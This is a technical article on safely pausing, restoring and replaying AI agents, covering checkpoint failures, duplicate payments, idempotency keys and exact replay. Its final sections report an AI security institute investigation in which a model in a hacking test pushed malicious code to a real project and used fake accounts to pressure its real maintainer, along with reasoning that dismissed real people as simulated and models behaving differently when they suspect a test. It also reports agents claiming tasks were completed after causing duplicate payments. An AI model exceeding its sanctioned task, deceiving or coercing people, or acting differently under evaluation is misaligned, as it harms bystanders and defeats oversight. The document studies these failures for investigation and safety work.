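To preserve evidence, the operator should make a separate copy before anyone resumes the agent or rolls it back. The copy should include the full checkpoint history, the long-term stores, and the sandbox's files and memory. It should be stored where neither the agent nor routine clean-up can reach it, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) and a note of who made the copy and when. E2B's snapshots are a good starting point because they capture memory and can start a new sandbox without altering the saved copy.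 But the original sandbox can continue running after a snapshot, so the operator has to halt the agent's outputs before taking one.

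## Resuming from a checkpoint: a 2026 test of five agent systems

Even when an operator restores a checkpoint exactly as the software saved it, the agent may do harm when it continues. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues measured how often this danger arises by running 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and restoring one checkpoint from every run. They found a problem in at least two thirds of the runs.

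A restored agent mixes states from different times. Parts that the checkpoint leaves out may keep their newer state or start again from nothing, and the outside world doesn't go back. Wu and colleagues consider a restart sound if the same combination could have arisen in a run without a rollback. They call this "execution continuity" and describe five ways to lose it.

- Missing internal state: the checkpoint leaves out something that the agent still needs. Suppose an agent checks a settings file, and the checkpoint records that the check passed but doesn't include the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from a template, and the agent puts settings into service that nobody has checked.
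- Inconsistent state: the restored parts come from different moments. An agent repairs a faulty program and tests it. The restore brings back the conversation from after the test and the program from before the repair, so the agent submits the faulty version as tested.
- A changed outside world: the saved state was right at the time but no longer is. An agent has a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company during the pause, and the restored agent still sends her the next document.
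- A different outcome on rerunning: the agent repeats a step and gets another result, because a model's output can vary between runs. For example, an agent runs a random selection of tests and finds a defect, but crashes before recording it. The rerun selects other tests, misses the defect, and the agent releases the program. If each run has a 30% chance of missing the defect, five reruns have an 83% chance of producing at least one pass.
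- A forgotten external effect: the agent changed something outside itself after the checkpoint, and the restore removes its record of having done so. An agent requests a new password from a cloud provider and crashes before writing it down. After the restore it requests another, and the first stays valid without anyone keeping track of it.

### Three demonstrations

The double payment mentioned earlier happened in LangGraph. One node of the graph submitted the payment and checked the receipt, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after a node has finished. The payment went through, but the receipt check failed, so the newest checkpoint still showed an approved, unpaid invoice. LangGraph ran the node again, and the payment service paid a second time under the same approval. Giving the payment its own node would have prevented this case, but a crash between the payment and the next checkpoint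 would still have led to a second payment.

In Hermes, an agent removed malicious code from a software project and ran a security check, which the project passed. The user then restored the files from before the clean-up. The agent's records still contained the passing result, so the agent released the project with the malicious code back in it.

The Cline demonstration used a mail service that applies each command to whichever mailbox is currently active. The agent set up a forwarding rule in a test mailbox, as instructed, then switched to a real mailbox to look something up. The user then restored the task history to the point before the rule was created, but the real mailbox was still active in the mail service. The agent created the rule again, this time in the real mailbox, and real emails started going to the forwarding address.

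### How often the failures occurred

For the main test, Wu and colleagues took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, whose tasks include operating a computer, querying databases and acting in a simulated household. They ran each task on all five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Each run continued to the end while software recorded what the agent read, changed and saved. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own command. They counted a failure only if it appeared after the restore, and they repeated the later steps three times to see whether the outcome changed.

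| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86.5% | 94.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 28.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Different outcome on rerunning | 65.7% | 79.5% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Forgotten external effect | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

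Most of the differences come from what each system saves in a checkpoint, as described earlier. LangGraph and CrewAI checkpoints leave out files and often lacked something the agent needed, but what they saved came from a single moment and was consistent. With Hermes and Cline, the restored files didn't match the restored conversation in about 70% of runs. E2B's snapshots of the whole sandbox had neither problem, but half of its runs still turned out differently the second time.

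The rate for forgotten effects is only 2.3% because most of the tasks involve local files, databases or simulated rooms, and hardly any involve sending a payment or a message that the agent can't take back. An agent that pays invoices causes such an effect with every task it completes, so this rate is no guide to its risk.

### How far to trust the rates

Wu and colleagues call these failures security failures, but they count a piece of state as "security-relevant" if changing it can make the task fail or alter its outcome, which includes ordinary mistakes. The 67.7% therefore means that rerunning often changed something important to the task, not that two thirds of restarts open a security hole. However, the researchers picked 30 of the failures and showed that an attacker could exploit every one.

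AI agents did the first analysis of each run, and the researchers then checked all the runs by hand. By their count, 98.7% of the reported failures were real and the analysis had missed very few. It did worst on forgotten effects, finding 90% of them, so their true number is probably about 44 instead of 40.

All the agents used one model, DeepSeek-V4. Another model might produce more or fewer different outcomes when rerun. The results for missing and inconsistent state depend mainly on the software around the model and would probably be similar with any model that uses files in the same way.

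The test chose checkpoints at random, but after an ordinary pause an operator would normally restore the newest one, which leaves less work to repeat and less to contradict. The rates are therefore closer to what an operator should expect when going back to a point before an agent began to misbehave. They could also be too low, since a run that passed with one checkpoint might have failed with another.

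CrewAI's 0% for a changed outside world is doubtful because Wu and colleagues give two accounts of when it saves. Their method description says it saves after each completed task, which is also the default in CrewAI's documentation. But they attribute the 0% to its saving at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything outside. If each benchmark task ran as a single CrewAI task, saving only at the end would have left nothing to rerun, yet 79.5% of CrewAI's runs changed on rerunning. Saving at the start fits that figure better. The 0% would then result from saving early, and a developer who saved more often could lose the advantage. Cline also scored 0%, although the mailbox demonstration shows that it can fail in this way.

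Tests without an AI model confirm that the frameworks themselves cause part of the trouble. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) ran scripted programs on five frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and found that no two handled a resume the same way. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. When resumed after an interrupt, LangGraph didn't repeat work that had a saved result, but it did when resumed after the process was killed. An operator who uses a hard stop should therefore expect repeats that didn't appear in tests of the approval step. The latest checkpoint may also be missing. CrewAI's documentation describes saving as "best-effort", so if a save fails, the software logs an error and the agent carries on.

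### Acting first or recording first

A developer might try to prevent forgotten effects by choosing whether the action or the checkpoint comes first. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources such as cloud servers. In each workflow, they caused a failure between the two steps and then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

When the agent acted before recording the action, the restart went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically because the agent repeated an action, such as a payment. When it recorded the action as done before acting, 93 went wrong, typically because the restarted agent skipped an action it had never taken. The results were nearly the same for all three kinds of action.

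These figures give the risk once a stop falls in the gap, not how often that happens. Suppose the gap lasts two seconds and an agent makes 30 payments an hour. The agent spends one minute of every hour in the gap, so a stop at a random moment has a 1 in 60 chance of falling there. If an operator stops 500 such agents at once, about eight of them will have a payment whose status is unknown.

Both orders fail because the record has only two values, done and not done. A durable effect record, which is a log that a rollback doesn't change, can add a third, started but with no recorded result. Before acting, software outside the agent writes "about to pay" with the details, and afterwards it adds the result. If a crash comes in between, the missing result shows that the software has to find out whether the payment went through. The remedies below differ in how they do that.

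### Idempotency keys

Checking whether an action took effect before repeating it often works, but it can fail when the original request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in simulated services, including billing and email, that sometimes failed to answer a request. When the service had carried out the request and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

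Li proves that better checking can't solve this. Suppose a payment instruction gets no reply, and it is either lost or will arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. Software that always makes a lost payment within time T has to send a second instruction by then. If δ is longer than T plus the time new payments take to show up in a lookup, the software will also send a second instruction when the first is merely late, and the supplier gets paid twice. Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of cases. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

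An idempotency key avoids the problem by letting the bank recognise the repeat. Here is how it works for the invoice:

1. Software creates a unique label for this payment and saves it.
2. It sends the label with the payment instruction.
3. The bank carries out the payment and stores the label with the result.
4. If the same label arrives again, the bank makes no new payment and returns the stored result.

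At most one instruction with that label takes effect, so it doesn't matter whether the first was lost, late or successful. When Li offered keys for every action that could cause a duplicate, agents used them in 98% of cases and the share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second.

A restore makes that mistake more likely, because an agent restored to a point before the payment may generate a new key. In tests for *ACRFence* with a simulated bank, this led to a second payment in all 10 trials. Software outside the agent should therefore create the key and save it in the effect record before the first attempt. It can then reuse the saved key even if the restored agent supplies a different one.

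The bank has to cooperate as well. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes common rules for web services. A service should report a conflict if a repeated request arrives while it is still processing the original. It should refuse a key it has already seen if the content is different, so a restarted agent that misreads the amount as €8,400 would get an error. A client can't assume that a service honours keys, and services have to publish how long keys remain valid.

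For pauses, the main weakness is how long the service keeps each key. Nuvei's *Idempotency support* lists fifteen minutes for that payment processor. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company may delete keys in the older version of its interface once they are at least 24 hours old. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours, and Stripe's *API v2 overview* lists 30 days for the newer version. After that, the service treats a request with the same key as a new payment. A three-day investigation would outlast all of these periods except the 30 days. The operator should note when the keys of unfinished payments expire, and settle those payments during the pause.

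A returned result can also be an error. Stripe's older interface stores a server error along with the key and returns the same error to every repeated request. The key still prevents a second charge, but resending the request won't complete a payment that failed.

### Transactions and compensating actions

A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is routine within one database but much harder across a bank, a mail server and a booking site. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that approximates transactions across such systems by handling reversible and irreversible actions differently.

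The paper's example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them later, but it holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the software deletes the waiting email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order. Each cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. In a test, the software held back all 500 emails that should not go out and sent all 500 that should. *Cordon* (2026) applies a similar method to a whole task and releases the task's external effects only after checking everything together.

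The outbox described earlier works on the same principle. With either method, a crash can still happen after a payment is released but before it is recorded, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim to guarantee exactly one execution through every crash. If a transaction has two irreversible actions, one can also succeed while the other fails.

Compensation leaves traces too. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, a supplier who was paid twice has to send the money back, and a second email asking people to ignore the first doesn't make them forget it. Compensation also requires knowing exactly what to undo, and the agent may no longer have that information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the supplier's account number later turns out to be false, the company can find every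 payment that relied on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism.

### Checking again before acting

Keys and transactions don't help when a payment hasn't gone out but is no longer appropriate. The invoice may now be disputed, or the supplier may have changed banks. So the software has to check again after a pause and decide which changes should stop the agent.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared two kinds of check on actions such as deleting files and granting access. A version check blocks the action if anyone has changed the record since the agent read it. A condition check blocks it only if a listed requirement no longer holds. Both stopped all the unsafe actions that the listed conditions covered. The version check also blocked 80% of the harmless cases, such as when someone had only updated an audit entry, while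 the condition check blocked none. But when the researchers added five unlisted dangers, the condition check missed all five.

For the invoice agent, the list might require that the invoice is still open, the supplier's account number is unchanged, the approval is unused and the agent still has permission to pay. After a long pause, using both checks seems sensible. If a condition fails, the software blocks the payment. If the conditions hold but the record has changed, it shows the change to a person, at least for large amounts.

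The check also has to happen in the same step as the action. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. Nobody can lock a company's ledger and a bank's books in one step, so the final check should come immediately before the payment. The version number must also come from the software's own record of what the agent read. When the model supplied the number, some unsafe actions got through because the number was wrong.

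Systems need to record when an approval is used, even if they are never restored from a checkpoint. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a simulation of long-term personal assistants, one agent carried out an approved action on day 6, learned on day 7 that it had succeeded, and then tried to use the same approval again on days 7, 9 and 13. A restore makes this problem worse by bringing back a used approval. In the *ACRFence* tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again both times, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

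That list also has to work when several processes restart at the same time. Khan had several processes resume the same waiting approval, and in most tests each of them carried out the approved action, so ten processes could make ten payments. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. With this fix, only one of ten processes went ahead.

Permissions and approvals are easier to recheck if the agent's notes are specific. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depended on the situation, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. The note "the account is valid now" seems true whenever someone reads it, but "Account ending 4417 matched version 12 of the supplier record on Monday at 10:05" can be compared with version 13. In the mailbox demonstration, the rule would have gone to the right place if the command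 had named the test mailbox. A precise note can still be out of date, so the check is still needed.

Notes that spell out the next step, the environment and what counts as success also make a rerun less likely to take different actions. Wu and colleagues found that without such details, small differences in the model's output can grow into different actions.

Finally, the newest checkpoint may be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version at checkpoint A and a later edit at checkpoint B that failed a required check. The agent should continue from A, provided the approval still applies. The operator also has to consider the agent's next step, because a checkpoint may be safe for repeating a read but not for repeating a payment.

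### Paying the invoice exactly once

These remedies are enough to finish the invoice example. The operator stopped the agent on Monday, just after it had told the bank to pay €4,800, and wants to restart it on Thursday. The company in this example uses an outbox, so a separate sending program has the bank credentials. The company's bank lets customers look up payments and keeps idempotency keys for 48 hours.

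1. On Monday at 10:14, before sending anything, the sending program wrote an entry in its effect record. It contained the invoice number, the supplier's account, the amount, the manager's approval and an idempotency key. The program marked the approval as used for this payment only, and then sent the instruction. The stop came before the bank's reply, so the entry has no result.
2. On Thursday the operator starts the sending program while the agent is still paused. New payments stay blocked, and a lock in the database ensures that only one copy of the program runs.
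3. The program looks for entries without a result and finds the €4,800. It asks the bank about a payment with that reference.
4. The bank reports that it paid the supplier on Monday. The program saves the transaction number in its effect record and in the company's ledger, and sends no further instruction.
5. The operator restores the agent's checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved and unpaid. Before the agent takes a step, the software changes this to "paid on Monday, confirmed by the bank on Thursday" and adds the transaction number. It also removes the pending payment.
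6. The agent resumes and reads the supplier's reminder. Since the reminder has the same invoice number, the agent replies that the payment went out on Monday. If it tries to pay anyway, the sending program finds the completed entry and returns the old transaction number.

The bank could have given other answers in the fourth step, and the program needs a rule for each.

| Bank's answer | What the sending program does |
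|---|---|
| Paid | Records the transaction number and sends nothing |
| Finally rejected | Checks the invoice, account, permission and approval again, then makes a new entry with a new key and pays |
| Still processing | Waits and asks again |
| No record, key still valid | Sends the same instruction with the same key |
| No record, key expired | Waits until the bank's maximum processing time has passed and asks again; if there is still no record, proceeds as after a rejection |

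On Thursday the key is a day out of date, so resending it could cause a second payment. The last rule is safe only if the lookup is up to date and the bank guarantees that it won't carry out an old instruction after a certain time. Without that guarantee, a person has to ask the bank to cancel the original instruction and confirm the cancellation before the program sends a new one.

The manager's approval remains valid even if the bank is slow, as long as the approval is for this one payment. If the bank rejected the first attempt, the approval can cover a second attempt with the same amount and account, unless it has expired. If anything about the payment has changed, the manager has to decide again.

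The sending program does the checking because the agent's own report is poor evidence. In Li's tests, agents that had caused a duplicate reported the task as completed in 90% of cases. The operator should also switch off any automatic resending in the underlying software. Automatic resending reduced the share of cases in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model could check.

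### If the bank offers no way to check

A bank without a lookup may still accept idempotency keys. The operator can then check on the original instruction by resending it with the same key, since the bank returns the original result. The operator has to do this before the key expires, which for some services means within minutes of the stop.

If the bank offers neither lookups nor keys, no software on the company's side can guarantee exactly one payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a layer that detects duplicates or stopping so a person can reconcile the records. A duplicate detector at the company can block a second instruction, but it can't show what happened to the first. For the invoice, the sending program therefore marks the payment as "result unknown" and holds it. A person then checks the bank statement, phones the bank or asks the supplier whether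 the money has arrived.

Handing the case to a person works fairly well. When Li's simulated services had no lookup, the strongest models asked a person in 87% of cases. Their duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% with a lookup, because a lookup that doesn't yet show a late payment gives false confidence. Software can also make models less cautious by overstating its safeguards. One safety layer displayed a message that it would check before any repeat, but its check couldn't detect a late request either. With that message, GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 3% of cases where the request was still on its way, down from 12%, and duplicates in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

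Sometimes a payment falls due before anyone knows whether the first attempt went through, and the company has to decide whether to pay again. Suppose a late payment costs €40 in fees. A double payment costs €100 in staff time, plus a 5% chance of never recovering the €4,800, for an average of €340. If p is the probability that the first payment went through, paying again is cheaper only if p × 340 is less than (1 − p) × 40, which means p must be below about 11%. The operator stopped the agent after it had sent the instruction, so p is probably much higher. The company should keep holding the payment, tell the supplier why, and pay again only if the manager approves it as a possible duplicate.

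## Replaying a model's behaviour: exact reproduction and the UK institute's reruns

An agent that repeats a step and gets a different result is a hazard at restart and a problem for investigators. Suppose the invoice agent has sent €4,800 to a bank account that nobody at the company recognises. The investigators have a log of what it did, but they also want to put it back in the same position and see whether it does the same thing again. Exact replay reproduces the run number for number, while statistical replay runs the agent many times from the same point and counts how often it sends the money to that account.

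### What a running model holds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights don't change as it writes. Storing 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB.

The part that grows during a conversation is the cache of processed text, usually called the key-value cache. For every token so far, each layer of the model keeps a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses again for later tokens. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Take an open-weight model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers per head, stored in 2 bytes each. (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has this layout.) Each token then needs

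80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 GB, while the text, at roughly four characters a token, takes up 0.4 MB. If an operator pauses 500 agents with conversations of this length, the caches add up to 16 TB and the texts to 200 MB.

The running state also includes the sampling settings. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. To repeat the picks, investigators need the settings and the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. A busy server also processes many requests together in a batch, whose size can slightly change the result.

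Investigators can often do without the cache, because running the recorded text through the same weights reproduces nearly the same values. It also gives them the probability of each token the model wrote. If the agent chose the wrong account with a probability of 97%, it would probably do so again, whereas a choice with a probability of 2% may have been a rare accident. But the agent may have made the decision earlier, in its reasoning before the account number, so investigators need the full text of that reasoning as well as the weights. A company that rents its model from a provider often has neither the weights nor the full reasoning.

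### Freezing a model on its GPU

An operator who wants the exact state has to copy it from the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without changing the program. The method combines cuda-checkpoint, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, with CRIU, an open-source tool that saves running Linux programs.

1. The software blocks new commands to the GPU and waits for the current work to finish. If this takes more than ten seconds, it gives up and tries to let the program carry on as before.
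2. It suspends the parts of the program that run on the ordinary processor.
3. It copies the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory and releases the GPU.
4. It writes everything to disk.

To restore the program, the software loads the files, copies the data back to the GPU and unblocks the commands.

Without the second step, some programs, such as the model-running software Ollama, would detect that the GPU has stopped responding and restart the work. The GPU has to be locked first because the lock doesn't work on a program that is already frozen. If an operator has already frozen the program with the usual container tools, CRIUgpu briefly lets it run again, which is another reason to halt an agent's outputs before taking a snapshot.

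Blocking the GPU took half a second with a version of the older model GPT-2 that filled 58 GB of GPU memory. Copying is slower. Stoyanov and colleagues took 77 seconds to save Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, while it was training on one H100 GPU with 54 GB of memory in use. Writing to disk took 47 of those seconds, and restoring the model took 39 seconds. The servers used hard disks, so faster storage would reduce these times. In another test, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs, from 13 seconds for one to 26 for two and 55 for four. At the rate for the Llama model, saving the contents of a server with eight full 80 GB GPUs would take about 15 minutes.

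In February 2025 the method's limits ruled out most large models. The program had to run on a single machine and could only be restored on one with the same number and type of GPUs. The method also couldn't save programs that use NCCL, the NVIDIA library commonly used to exchange data between GPUs in large models. Stoyanov and colleagues expected a later NVIDIA driver to add support for NCCL.

Even a perfect snapshot would be of limited help to investigators, because it records the state only at the moment of freezing, and the agent may have taken the action under investigation, such as sending a payment, minutes earlier. On a shared server, the snapshot also contains the conversations of other customers, whose work stops during the copying. A snapshot is most useful when someone freezes the model partway through a response that the log doesn't yet contain.

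### The same prompt, different answers

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely token and makes no random choices.

The difference comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this kind of difference can change which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the two answers diverge.

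The order varies mainly because the GPU programs, called kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending the prompt can't control. Many engineers assumed that the order varied because thousands of parallel calculations on a GPU finish at unpredictable times. The technical blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels* calls this explanation "mostly wrong". A well-built system that processes the same batch twice gets the same result to the last digit.

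The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in September 2025. It asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, using a temperature of zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, a count that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

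Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers in the same order however many requests there are. All 1,000 answers came out identical. These kernels are slower because the fixed order isn't the fastest one for every batch size. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Morph reports a smaller slowdown of about 34%. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines that run models and serve their answers, both added a similar optional mode in late 2025.

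An operator has to make that choice before an incident. If the agent ran with ordinary kernels on a busy server, switching to batch-invariant ones afterwards won't reproduce what it did, because they add the numbers in a different order from the original run. An exact replay also needs the same software version, usually the same type of GPU, and the random seed if the temperature was above zero. Replaying an agent also requires the recorded reply to every tool call, because if the invoice agent asks the bank for a balance again on Thursday, it will get Thursday's balance instead of the one it originally received.

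With all of this in place, investigators can check the log, since a text that the replay reproduces token for token almost certainly came from that model with those inputs. They can also examine the model's internal calculations at the moment of the decision, which a log alone doesn't allow. But in an exact replay the agent will pay into the wrong account every time, and to find out why, investigators have to change something, such as removing a suspicious email. They then need many runs with the email and many without, because when the model is choosing between two almost equally likely options, even a trivial edit can change its choice and everything the agent does afterwards.

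### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this statistical approach after an incident in its laboratory. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

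In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model had internet access, which was standard in AISI's tests at the time, and that its cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

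During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. So perhaps it attacked because it misread the situation, and would have stopped if it had known they weren't part of the exercise. The log isn't enough to tell, because it records only what the model did with the information it had.

### Rerunning the scenario with more information

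In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) put the model back in the same position and changed the information it had. Long agent runs produce more text than a model can take in, so the software regularly replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model then works from. The researchers had the software produce such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", with neutral ones and made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was real. One edit stated that the attack would affect real people.

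Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the replies to its tool calls, based on the contents of the original run, so none of the calls reached a real system. They tested ten models, running 25 continuations at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, or 225 per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainer was out of scope and that the model should undo what it had already done. With that section added, the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

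Samples of 25 are small, but large enough for this comparison. If the model continues in 25 of 25 runs, the true rate is probably above 89%. Continuing in 3 of 25 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. A prohibition therefore had a large effect, though it didn't always work, while facts alone had no effect.

In separate runs from the same summaries, the researchers asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked when given the same summary as a task to continue. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed this mismatch, including two from OpenAI. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was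 real, the mismatch was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

A saved state also lets investigators question a model during a run without affecting the run. In the 25 continuations with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

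The model's arguments were often poor. In 83% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a simulation, though many real programmers use them. In 12% it cited the date being in 2026, though that was the correct year. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They concede that their evidence for the role of training is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

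### What the reruns show about causes

The reruns give good evidence against the idea that the model attacked because it lacked information. The researchers supplied the missing facts and kept the rest of the setting the same, and the attacks continued. The main strength of the method is that it can test an explanation in this way. An investigator who only read the log would see the word "personas" and might reasonably conclude that a clearer description of the test would have prevented the incident.

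It is harder to say what did cause the attack. The arguments in the model's reasoning may have driven its actions, or it may have been going to continue regardless and produced the arguments along the way. The questions put to the model don't settle this, because being asked directly whether an attack would cause harm is different from working through a task. In 43% to 89% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model, their reasoning never considered harm to real people.

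The reruns also differed from the original run because the model worked from an edited summary and received invented replies. Even the runs with no added facts used more neutral wording than the original, so they can't show how much the word "persona" contributed.

The meaning of the rates depends heavily on where the reruns began. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs. The reruns started from a point where one of these runs had already gone badly wrong, when the model had created an account and its next step was to submit the code. Continuing in every sample therefore means that the model almost never turned back from that point, not that it would attack somebody in every test. The definition of continuing was also broad and included preparing an attack. When models did stop, they typically left what they had already done in place, so someone who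 halts an agent at this point would still have to clean up after it.

Investigators who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can also misread a run. Järviniemi and colleagues found refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model. They think these came from a second model, which writes the summaries and refused because of the subject. Someone without the full reasoning could mistake these refusals for the agent's objections to the attack.

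### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a hacking exercise with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
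| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour appeared in more than one run and in models from more than one company, but the percentages should be read with care. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher if those runs had continued. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse in a setting with fewer obstacles. Opus 5 also simulated the environment and classified the results, including its own.

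### Models that recognise the test

A rerun is a test, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The rerun may overstate the danger if the model thinks it is in a simulation and does things it would not do to real people, or understate it if the model suspects it is being checked and behaves better than usual.

In 89% of runs in the new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of the main results for the replayed incident, and its 32% in the table is weak evidence of how it would act on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models made such statements in fewer than 10%.

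The Mythos 5 results are easier to trust because the model considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, although it recognised this in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models attacked far less but suspected a test much more often. Better training might explain the improvement, but the models might also have become better at spotting the test, and AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree on why the newer ones did better.

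Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, examining the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such estimates, nobody can correct the test results for its effect.

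For this reason, if a developer retrains a model after an incident and reruns the recorded scenario, a clean result doesn't prove that the problem is gone. The new model may recognise the scenario as a test, and if the incident is public, its training data may include accounts of it. A clean result is more convincing if the model also behaves well in new scenarios with different details, and if its reasoning shows that it took the situation to be real.

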